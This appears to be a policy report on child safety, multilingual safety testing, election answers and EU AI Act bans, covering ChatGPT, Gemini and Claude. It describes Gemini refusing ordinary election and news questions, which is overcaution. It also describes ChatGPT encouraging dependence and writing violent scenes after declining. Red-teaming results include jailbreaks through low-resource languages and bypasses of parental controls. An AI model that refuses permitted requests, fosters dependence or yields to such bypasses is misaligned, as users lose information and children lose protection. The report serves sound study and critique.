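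An adult placed in the teenage version can keep using it or prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it, so an adult who dislikes behavioural analysis may be able to avoid it by completing Persona's check. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticised OpenAI for promoting the check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometric.

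In January OpenAI planned to start the system in the EU within weeks. Its later *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* still described it as coming soon. The rules are different in Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. An early version of the help page gave users there 60 days to verify after a prompt before they lost some features, according to Console & PC Gaming.

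#### How errors harm different people

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI has not published the share of adults the system mistakes for minors, so the 3 percent in the following example is invented.

Suppose 1 million accounts list an adult's date of birth, but 100,000 of them belong to teenagers. The model misses 12 percent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 3 percent of the adults.

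| Actual user | Gets the teenage version | Gets the adult version |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| Adult | 27,000 | 873,000 |

The 12,000 missed teenagers can get content that the provider considers unsuitable for them, and their parents get no alerts. The 27,000 wrongly flagged adults lose some content until they prove their age. A stricter setting might miss only 6 percent of teenagers but wrongly flag 8 percent of adults. It would protect 6,000 more teenagers and restrict 45,000 more adults.

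Most adults who are misclassified as under 18 can correct the error in about a minute with a phone camera. This is harder for someone who has no valid document, or who is hiding from a violent former partner and doesn't want to send anyone a photo. Some adults are also more likely to be misclassified than others. For example, a teacher who plans algebra lessons every afternoon may use the product in much the same way as a pupil.

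Adults wrongly given the teenage version of ChatGPT have a reason to correct the mistake, but a 15-year-old given the adult version usually doesn't, so complaints will mostly reveal the first kind of error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults stuck in the teenage version who worried about the privacy of proving their age, but there is no similar stream of complaints from teenagers who got too much freedom. This difference supports OpenAI's choice to apply the stricter version when it is unsure of a user's age, provided that adults can correct mistakes easily.

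Mistaking teenagers for adults would matter more if the adult version contained more adult material. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text chats, but its advisory council on wellbeing unanimously objected, partly because it expected minors to find ways to access them. In March 2026, OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely.

#### A test with adult accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would detect a teenage user. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually told ChatGPT they were 13. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

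A handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate, and the system may need more than a week of behaviour to change its prediction. But a user repeatedly stating that they are 13 is about as clear a signal as OpenAI will get without a document. It could at least apply the stricter defaults to that conversation while it decides about the account.

### What changes for a teenager in ChatGPT

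On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined its protections for teenagers into ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. It reduces content involving graphic violence, risky viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI also promises not to show teenagers ads. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks and to check images for private content before uploading them.

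A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. The parent can then turn off voice, image generation or memory, but can't read the teenager's conversations. They can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT won't work, and study hours, when new chats start in a mode that offers hints instead of answers. Parents can turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content, though other protections for teenagers remain.

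According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. The controls therefore depend on the teenager's continued agreement, which may suit a 17-year-old better than a 13-year-old.

The Institute found several ways around the controls. A teenager could bypass quiet hours by changing the device's time zone, and study hours by deleting a short tag from the message. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, one of its best results, but it answered as a partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It also wrote violent scenes right after saying it wouldn't. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

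#### Alerts about self-harm

If OpenAI's systems detect a possible risk of serious self-harm in the chat of a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, a small team of trained reviewers examines the chat. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert includes only the information the parent needs to help. OpenAI also alerts parents when it bans a teenager over conversations about violence, and in August 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders.

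The Institute tested the alerts with more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. Testers posed as four teenagers who openly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. These conversations triggered no alerts. Broader tests that ran for weeks triggered four, including one that arrived three days after the first serious disclosure.

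The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, but the Institute did not report how many were in each group, so its explanation is uncertain. It is still worrying that alerts failed on the accounts linked for longer. A parent who links accounts during a crisis would also need to know about the delay, which OpenAI added to a help page only after the test.

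Even with better detection, an alert to a parent could make a teenager's situation worse. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a reviewer who saw only a few of her messages might not know this before alerting him.

#### Answers to a teenager in crisis

The Institute also compared ChatGPT's answers before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists had selected 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

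| Answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent is about six answers and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more. They dropped from 63 to 3 percent on prompts about depression, and even on suicide and self-harm they fell from 88 to 77 percent. More answers recommended a trusted adult, which will help many teenagers but not those who are afraid of the adults at home. ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment.

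The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version did not necessarily cause these differences. Reviewers still judged much of the advice clinically sound. The results don't show that ChatGPT for Teens is worse than having no protections, but they give parents little reason to treat it as a crisis service.

Common Sense Media says that the Institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that the Institute has full control of its results. A separate group, the Family Online Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's parental controls earlier and also found weak age checks and delayed enforcement (TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*).

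### Gemini at home and at school

Children under 13, or a different age in some countries, can use Gemini only if a parent turns it on through Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. As of November 2026, parents could only allow Gemini or block it completely, although Google appeared to be working on daily time limits (Oberoi, 2026, *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats*). Google warns parents that its filters aren't perfect and that children should not treat Gemini as a friend or tell it secrets.

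In *Gemini with Teen Protections*, the Institute describes the version of Gemini for users aged 13 to 17 as essentially the adult product with more filters. It found no difference between answers for younger and older teenagers. It found the same problem in ChatGPT, so a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same protections even though their needs are quite different.

Gemini doesn't alert parents when children discuss self-harm, but code in a recent version of Google's Android app suggests that the company is building such a feature. The code includes a notice telling the child that a parent will be told about chats on hurting themselves. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) points out that the notice could discourage teenagers from raising the subject at all. That is a real drawback, but teenagers who later learned of a secret alert might never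 trust the chatbot or their parents again.

On 10 August 2026, Google began automatically turning on Gemini for students of all ages in Classroom, its platform for schools. Previously, it had done this only for students aged 18 and over. After school officials objected, Google announced on 3 November that Gemini and several other products would stay "entirely off" for schoolchildren until administrators turned them on, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026). CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026) reports that Google planned to start in the United States but had not yet set a date. The new default still doesn't require schools to ask parents before giving pupils access.

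### Safety policies for other companies' products

None of these settings apply when a teenager uses an app that another company has built on OpenAI's model. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies to help developers of such apps protect teenagers. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), the policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped OpenAI with the policies.

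OpenAI called them a starting point that does not include all of its internal safeguards. The six subjects do not include suicide and self-harm, so a developer who relied on the set alone would leave out one of the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also sets some binding duties for developers who serve minors. They must take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for the child's age. Before they process personal data from children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, they must set up zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store the prompts and answers. This protects children's privacy, but if a talking toy gives dangerous advice, OpenAI has no stored conversation to examine.

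### Finding and reporting child sexual abuse material

Bans on child sexual abuse material apply to users of every age. Companies find known images by hash matching, in which software converts an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with hashes of abuse images that child-protection organisations have already identified. This lets companies recognise a known image without keeping a collection of illegal pictures. They use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, because an ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel.

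Hash matching works well if a user uploads a known image and asks a chatbot to edit it. It is almost useless for checking what a model generates, because new images are not on any list. The sexualised images of children that Grok posted were new. To find such images, a provider needs a classifier that detects sexual content and estimates whether the person looks under 18. Estimating age this way is as uncertain as estimating it from a selfie, and an invented person has no real age to check the estimate against. A provider should therefore set a low threshold for blocking and accept that it will block some images of young-looking adults. Google uses both methods, checking for known material and for requests that may break its rules.

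US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI also reports other conduct, which can include grooming that involves no images. Anthropic reports to the relevant authorities when it detects child sexual abuse material, attempts to make or spread it, or a child who may be in imminent danger of abuse. Once analysts have confirmed that a generated image is illegal, they can add its hash to a shared list so that other companies recognise copies, but the person who made it can still generate another image that matches nothing on the list.

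## Gemini across countries and languages: staged release and multilingual tests

A hash identifies a known image in any country, but most other safeguards depend on language. A classifier that recognises a threat in English may miss the same threat in Tagalog, and a crisis line for Chicago doesn't help a user in São Paulo. A provider that offers one chatbot worldwide has to check its safeguards for each language and country, or accept that some users will have weaker protection.

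### Release by country and language

Google tests whether its protections work as intended before it extends a product to more countries and languages. It expands gradually to leave time for what it called in 2026 "safety considerations for different languages and regions". Its progress reports include no test results by language.

The chatbot now called Gemini is an early example of staged release. Google launched it as Bard in March 2023 in the United States and the United Kingdom, in English only. In May, Google expanded it to more than 180 countries and territories and added Japanese and Korean. In July, it added the European Union and Brazil and increased the number of languages to more than 40.

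Google released Bard by country and by language in separate steps. After the May expansion, a user in Kenya could talk to Bard in English but not officially in Swahili. The EU launch came later more because of privacy regulators' questions than because of the EU's languages, so a late launch doesn't necessarily mean that a company spent the extra time on safety tests. Bard went from three languages to more than 40 in only two months, during which Google could learn a lot from Japanese and Korean users but probably very little about how its safeguards would work in Bengali.

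Google still adds features in stages, by country and language. At its 2026 event for Brazil, it announced that Ask Maps, an AI feature, was arriving there in Portuguese (Google, 2026).

### What to check before adding a language

Suppose a provider has tested a chatbot thoroughly in American English and wants to offer it in Brazil. It can start by translating the existing test prompts into Portuguese and comparing the results. If the chatbot refuses nearly all requests for a fake bank message in English but only most of them in Portuguese, the safeguard works less well in Portuguese.

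Such comparisons need many prompts. If a safeguard fails on 2 percent of prompts in English and 4 percent in Portuguese, a test with 100 prompts in each language would find about two failures in English and four in Portuguese, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The provider would need about 1,100 prompts per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing five kinds of harm in 40 languages at that scale would produce 220,000 answers, which would take more than 3,600 hours to grade at one a minute.

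Slang and slurs need separate checks because they differ even between countries that share a language. "Rapariga" is an ordinary word for a girl in Portugal but an insult in parts of Brazil. A classifier trained on text from Portugal could miss the insult, and one trained on Brazilian text could flag a harmless message from Portugal.

The provider also has to change which crisis services the chatbot recommends in each country. The chatbot may tell a suicidal user in the United States to call 988, but a user in Brazil needs 188, the number of the Centro de Valorização da Vida. Someone should check that each number works, what hours the service is open and which languages its staff speak. A translated test might miss a hotline for the wrong country if it checks only whether the answer contains a hotline.

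Local experts can identify subjects that the original test didn't cover. An American test on election rumours may have many questions about postal votes, while a Brazilian one needs questions about electronic voting machines. The provider also needs reviewers who know the language well enough to judge flags and appeals after launch. A reviewer who relies on machine translation may mistake a slur for a neutral word, or a joke between friends for a threat.

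### Gemini's limits on election answers

A provider that doesn't trust its chatbot on a subject can make it refuse the whole subject, which is much quicker than checking the answers in every country. Google did this with elections, announcing in *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023) that from early 2024 it would restrict the types of election questions that Bard and its experimental AI search would answer. It cited "an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

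#### How the limits spread

Google introduced Gemini's limits on election-related queries in stages as elections approached. The Guardian's *Google’s AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) reported that Google made similar announcements in February 2024 about the European Parliament elections and in March about India's general election. Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* reported that by then the limits already applied in the US and India. Shortly before the European vote, they covered India, the US, the UK and the EU, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections*.

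TechCrunch noted that earlier in March the Indian government had told technology companies to get its approval before releasing new AI models, a demand it narrowed after criticism. The demand may have made Google more careful in India, but it can't have prompted the limits, which Google had announced three months earlier.

Google also extended the limits to other generative AI products, and they covered candidates, voting processes and results, according to MediaPost's *Google Places Further Restrictions On GenAI Products Ahead Of 2024 Elections* (2024). In practice they covered even more. Gemini refused questions about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, saying it could not help with "elections and political figures right now", as Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reported. People asking about the shooting, a major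 news event, were not seeking voting advice, but a filter broad enough to catch every question about a candidate will probably also catch news about that candidate.

#### The objection to refusing

The Daily Upside asked what Gemini was for if Google didn't trust it to answer questions about a local election. Other chatbots answered at least some of the questions that Gemini refused. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, ChatGPT and Perplexity correctly listed the candidates in the Welsh constituency of Alyn and Deeside, with links to reliable sources, and gave the right deadline for registering to vote.

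Google had good reason to be cautious, despite a few correct answers about one British constituency. In early 2024 a study by AI Democracy Projects and the news outlet Proof News found that AI tools gave inaccurate election information more than half the time, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

How much a refusal harms users depends on what they asked. If someone asks for a registration deadline, a refusal with a link to the election authority delays them by a minute, while a wrong date could keep them from voting. If they want to compare two parties' housing policies, a refusal withholds much more, because there may be no official page that compares them. A better approach than refusing all election questions would be to answer factual questions from verified data, summarise policies with sources, and decline to recommend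 a candidate.

#### The United States in late 2026

Google kept its limits on political responses after OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened theirs, according to AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini’s Political Responses*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. By the 2026 midterm elections, Google had moved towards answering from verified data in the United States. Richardson (2026), Google's head of trust and safety, wrote in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the Gemini app and Google's AI search features would direct users to polling locations and registration deadlines. The data came from state and local governments and the nonprofit Democracy Works, and the Associated Press supplied election results. Richardson did not mention the older restrictions.

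This approach depends on local partners. OpenAI also uses Democracy Works, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the information is available in the US "across languages". In a country where no organisation collects and updates such data, a provider would have to build the source itself or rely on web search. Anthropic tested whether questions about elections around the world triggered a web search by Claude. Its US set had over 200 prompts, each in three variations. The test shows whether Claude looks for current information, but a search can still return an outdated page.

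Part of Google's new system failed a week before the vote. On 27 October 2026, a user posted screenshots in which AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, declined to say who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found the next day that AI Mode referred users to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission, while the Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals. Some users accused Google of political interference because AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024.

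Google replied that its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones. It said there was "a technical gap with 2020" and that the same problem affected the 2022 Senate races. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) found that AI Mode named Biden by late morning on 29 October.

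AI Mode's failure to say who won the 2020 US election depended on the country the user appeared to connect from. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collects tests in which AI Mode answered normally when reporters connected through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. A journalist in the UK also got Biden's name until she made her connection appear to come from the US. Molloy objected that nobody outside Google could check the company's explanation.

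That is true, but one detail in Molloy's account supports Google. AI Mode also refused to answer a question about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election, and her last race was in 2022, one of the years Google named. Google would have had little reason to include that question in a block designed to please Trump. Either way, Google could have found the fault with a few dozen prompts by asking who won each recent election, using the same wording in several countries.

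The answers that replaced refusals are often incomplete. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but Google's AI mentioned a state's election website in only 55.6 percent of responses and ChatGPT in 39.4 percent. Just before the vote, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. These results suggest that Google should attach the official link to every answer about voting. They don't show that it should have kept the blanket refusal, because omitting the official website is much less harmful than giving a wrong date.

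#### Brazil

Evidence conflicts on whether Gemini's limits applied in Brazil in 2026. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by a Brazilian technology institute, put questions in Portuguese to seven chatbots in March and again in May. Most of the questions asked who the best candidate was for president or for governor in one of five states. The researchers opened a new free account for each tool and started a new conversation for each prompt, so that earlier chats couldn't influence the answers. The table shows the share of answers in which each tool ranked or prioritised candidates.

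| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

Gemini clearly did not refuse all election questions in Brazil that spring. The researchers counted any ranking of candidates, whatever the criterion, so the figures do not mean that Gemini told nine out of ten users how to vote. In the answers they reprinted from Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity, each tool declined to name a best candidate but listed the main contenders, usually with their standing in the polls. The institute counted this strictly because Brazil's electoral court had banned AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks.

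Judging by the May percentages, each tool had about 11 graded answers, so one answer changes a result by about nine points. ChatGPT's increase therefore amounts to no more than one or two answers. Meta AI's change is far too large to be due to chance. In March it systematically blocked election questions, and in May every answer ranked candidates. Meta had moved to a new family of models in April, which ITS Rio suggests may explain the difference. If so, a model update removed a safeguard just after a new rule made it more important. A provider should repeat its tests in each country after such an update, even if the product looks the same to users.

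In September, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that Gemini was blocking questions about candidates, parties and the electoral calendar in Brazil and referring users to the electoral court. Google may have tightened the limits before the October vote, or the article may describe the old global rule rather than report a new test. It dates the policy to 2023 and 2024 and quotes explanations without clearly identifying their source. The ITS Rio study is stronger evidence, though it can't show what Gemini did after May.

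Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it gave the electoral court, says the company offers its services globally while following each country's law. Gemini's behaviour on elections can therefore differ between countries, so a test in one country is weak evidence about the others. Google had ended the blanket refusal in the Gemini app in the US by late 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so everywhere.

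### Safety tests outside English

In the best-known early study, from 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 gave harmful help on fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English and 53 percent in Zulu. For 79 percent of the requests, it gave harmful help in at least one of the languages with little training data. This last figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying. The model is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current products.

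Also in 2023, Deng and colleagues found that the risk extended to ordinary users who weren't trying to get around the safeguards. When these users asked ChatGPT or GPT-4 unsafe questions, they were about three times as likely to get harmful answers in languages with little data as in well-resourced ones.

#### Singapore's regional exercise

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming exercise with participants from nine Asian countries. Fifty-four experts took part in person, and more than 300 people joined online. Using English and their own languages, they tested four models (Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, but not Gemini) for stereotypes about subjects such as gender, race and religion.

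About 69 percent of the successful attempts were in regional languages, but participants may have tried those languages more often, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models were more biased in them. A comparison would also need the number of failed attempts in each language. The exercise was more useful for finding stereotypes that an American tester would not have known to look for, such as assumptions about people from a particular Indian state or Indonesian island.

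#### The joint test by safety institutes

A later exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, was better suited to comparing languages. Participants also came from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.

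The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and had both people and a model grade the answers. They found that the strength of the safeguards varied by language and kind of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied.

Six thousand prompts, spread evenly over ten languages and five harms, give about 120 for each combination. That is enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 16 percent in one language and 5 percent in another, but not between 7 percent and 5 percent. The tested models also lacked the classifiers and account enforcement that surround a hosted product. Gemma 2's results therefore show roughly what Google's safety training achieved in each language, but they are a poor guide to the protection that a Gemini user gets.

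### Why safeguards weaken

Companies train models on far more text in English than in Telugu or Kiswahili, and they usually have more examples of refusals in English too. Some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, so safeguards still partly work outside English. But the transfer is uneven, and a model may be able to write a useful answer in a language yet fail to detect that the request breaks a rule.

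Poor translation can hide weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A literal translation of an English question about "shooting up" might ask about firing a gun into the air instead of injecting a drug. The model gives a harmless answer, which is recorded as a success even though the safeguard was never tested. Translation can also make a prompt so unnatural that no real user would write it.

Automated graders can distort the results further. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmful in English and 6 percent in Telugu. If the grader catches 95 percent of the harmful answers in English but only 70 percent in Telugu, the measured failure rates will be about 4.8 percent in English and 4.2 percent in Telugu. The provider would conclude that Telugu was safer and might work on English first. Google relies heavily on automated graders, so it needs people to check a sample of the graders' decisions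 in every language, including answers the graders passed.

Some harms don't exist in English, or matter much less there. A coded insult for a caste or a rumour about one region's water supply won't be in a test translated from American prompts. More data in a language helps only if it includes such examples with correct labels.

### Translated tests, local tests and multilingual classifiers

Translating one set of prompts is the easiest way to compare languages, because every model faces the same questions. Native speakers should correct the translations and replace details that make no sense locally. For instance, a request for a fake American social security card should become a request for a fake version of the local equivalent. These changes make the test more realistic but slightly less comparable across languages.

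Local writers can find harms that translation misses. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Cohere published about 900 prompts in each of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino. Native speakers wrote the prompts and marked each harm as global or local, so testers can check whether a model that handles global harms well fails on local ones. However, a higher failure rate on the Serbian prompts than on the Hindi ones may only mean that the Serbian writers were better at writing prompts that elicit harmful responses. Local tests also cost more, and a provider has to keep paying for them because slang and politics change.

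After launch, a multilingual classifier enforces the rules. One model can cover many languages and apply what it learns from languages with plentiful data to those with less. When OpenAI upgraded its Moderation endpoint in September 2024, it reported improvements in 98 percent of the 40 languages it tested. But a language can improve and still lag far behind English, and an average across languages can hide that gap. A single threshold can also produce many more false positives in one language than another, so the provider needs to measure recall and precision for each language and may have to set separate thresholds.

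The most sensible combination is probably a shared translated test in every language, a smaller local test in every country, and a multilingual classifier that the provider checks against both. For small languages, the local test may be the hardest part to fund because few customers would pay for it. Skipping it would save money, but the risk is highest in these languages because the model was trained on the least data in them.

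A provider that needs time to prepare tests can delay release in a country more easily than in a language. It can block connections from Brazil, but a model that has learned some Zulu may answer in Zulu even if the company doesn't list it as a supported language. The provider can make the chatbot decline messages in Zulu, but that would leave some Zulu speakers without a tool they find useful. If the provider lets the chatbot answer, it has in effect released the product in Zulu and needs to test it in that language.

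## EU bans and other national rules in products sold worldwide

Safeguards in products sold worldwide have to operate under laws that differ from country to country. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lists prohibited uses in Article 5. The Act can apply to a company anywhere in the world if it offers an AI system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

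The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) expect providers to exclude the practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act in their terms of use, and to build in safeguards where these are feasible and proportionate. A provider's options depend on what it knows about how its product is used. For example, Article 5 bans software that infers employees' emotions, but a provider may not know whether the voices its model analyses belong to employees. It can forbid this use in its terms, explain the restriction in its instructions and act if it learns of a violation. The employer must obey the ban regardless of the provider's terms.

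### Ten bans and two company policies

The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and two more since 2 December 2026. The table compares them with the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Wider" means the company forbids more than Article 5 does. Most of the clauses are in OpenAI's privacy rules and Anthropic's surveillance rules, but those on manipulation, exploitation and sexual material are in other sections.

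| Banned by Article 5 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm | Wider: no harm required | Wider: no harm required |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar harm | Wider: any vulnerability | Mostly wider: no significant harm required, but the practice must be deceptive or abusive |
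| Social scores that lead to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Wider: bans the scoring itself | Mixed: bans the scoring itself, but not if the person has been notified or consents |
| Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Close match | Wider: bans predictive policing |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Wider: any such database without consent | Wider: any collection of private biometric data without permission |
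| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Close match | Wider: applies everywhere, with the same exceptions |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Wider: any classification of people by biometric data | Slightly wider: same traits, fewer exceptions |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Wider: applies to everyone | Mixed: includes private users and recorded data, but allows tracking with consent |
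| Systems that make realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Wider: not limited to realistic material | Wider: bans all sexually explicit content |
| Systems that make child sexual abuse material | Wider: includes grooming | Wider: includes fiction and roleplay |

Some of the wording is very close to the AI Act's. Anthropic and the EU prohibit inferring the same list of traits from biometric data, including trade union membership. However, neither company gives the AI Act as its reason for these clauses, and similar wording alone doesn't show that the law caused them. OpenAI recorded in its changelog that it had clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the original bans began to apply, but it did not name the laws.

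The companies' rules go further mainly because they cover more places and people. A shop that uses software to read customers' emotions is outside the EU's emotion ban, which covers only work and education, and OpenAI's clause has the same limit. Anthropic's rule forbids it. If a shopping centre identifies visitors live by their faces, it breaks both companies' rules but not Article 5, whose ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. (EU data protection law may still forbid it.)

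Anthropic's rule on social scoring is narrower than Article 5's in one respect, because Article 5 has no exception for notice or consent. For example, a letting agency that rates applicants' trustworthiness from their social media posts and rejects those with low scores arguably satisfies Anthropic's rule if it notifies the applicants. Anthropic separately forbids users to break any law that applies to them, so this difference matters mostly outside the EU, where there may be no law against such scoring.

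The Act also exempts some people whom the policies cover. It places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and it excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security. The Commission's example of personal use is a homeowner with face recognition at the front door. Anthropic's policy has no general exception for homeowners, so one who used Claude to track a neighbour's visitors without their consent would violate it. A company can exempt a customer from its own rules, but EU law still applies to that customer.

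### The 2026 ban on tools that make intimate images

The EU added the last two bans through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that mostly simplified or delayed parts of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a ban during the negotiations.

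The Commission is investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, but that law leaves a gap. It applies to platforms and search engines, so it can cover an image tool inside X but not a separate "nudification" app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* contrasts the EU's ban with the approach in the United States and Britain, where regulators had concentrated on getting platforms to remove images after someone posted them. Removal is still necessary, but the victim's colleagues may see an image before it is taken down.

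#### What a provider must prevent

The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits providers from releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make non-consensual intimate material. This clearly covers an app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph.

The ban also covers general image tools if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or that someone reports, so adding a rule to the usage policy is not enough to comply.

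*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' published reasoning, gives examples of safeguards such as cleaning training data, training refusals, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recitals give no acceptable failure rate. An image tool that complies with 20 of 10,000 test requests to undress people might have adequate safeguards if competing tools fail as often, but those safeguards would be much harder to defend if competing tools fail only twice. The standard will therefore probably become stricter as safeguards improve.

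The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to EUbusiness's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply with the bans before they know the Commission's final interpretation.

A business or person who uses such a system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so a photographer whose editing software unexpectedly removes a strap has not broken it. The exemption for personal use doesn't protect someone who makes a fake nude where doing so is a crime, because the Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal.

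#### What the ban leaves out

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activities. The recitals list the intimate parts and exclude partial nudity that does not reveal them. Many of the bikini edits that Grok produced in early 2026 would probably fall outside this definition, but the ban would cover a picture with exposed buttocks. The company's later rule against putting real people in an intimate or sexual context is much broader.

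"Realistic" refers to the person and not the scene, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a colleague on the moon but not a cartoon nude. The person's consent must be explicit and apply to the specific image. Posing for a nude photograph, for example, is not consent to appear in an AI-made sex video. The ban does not cover changing the background of an existing nude, because this does not increase the exposure.

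#### Open models and the objections

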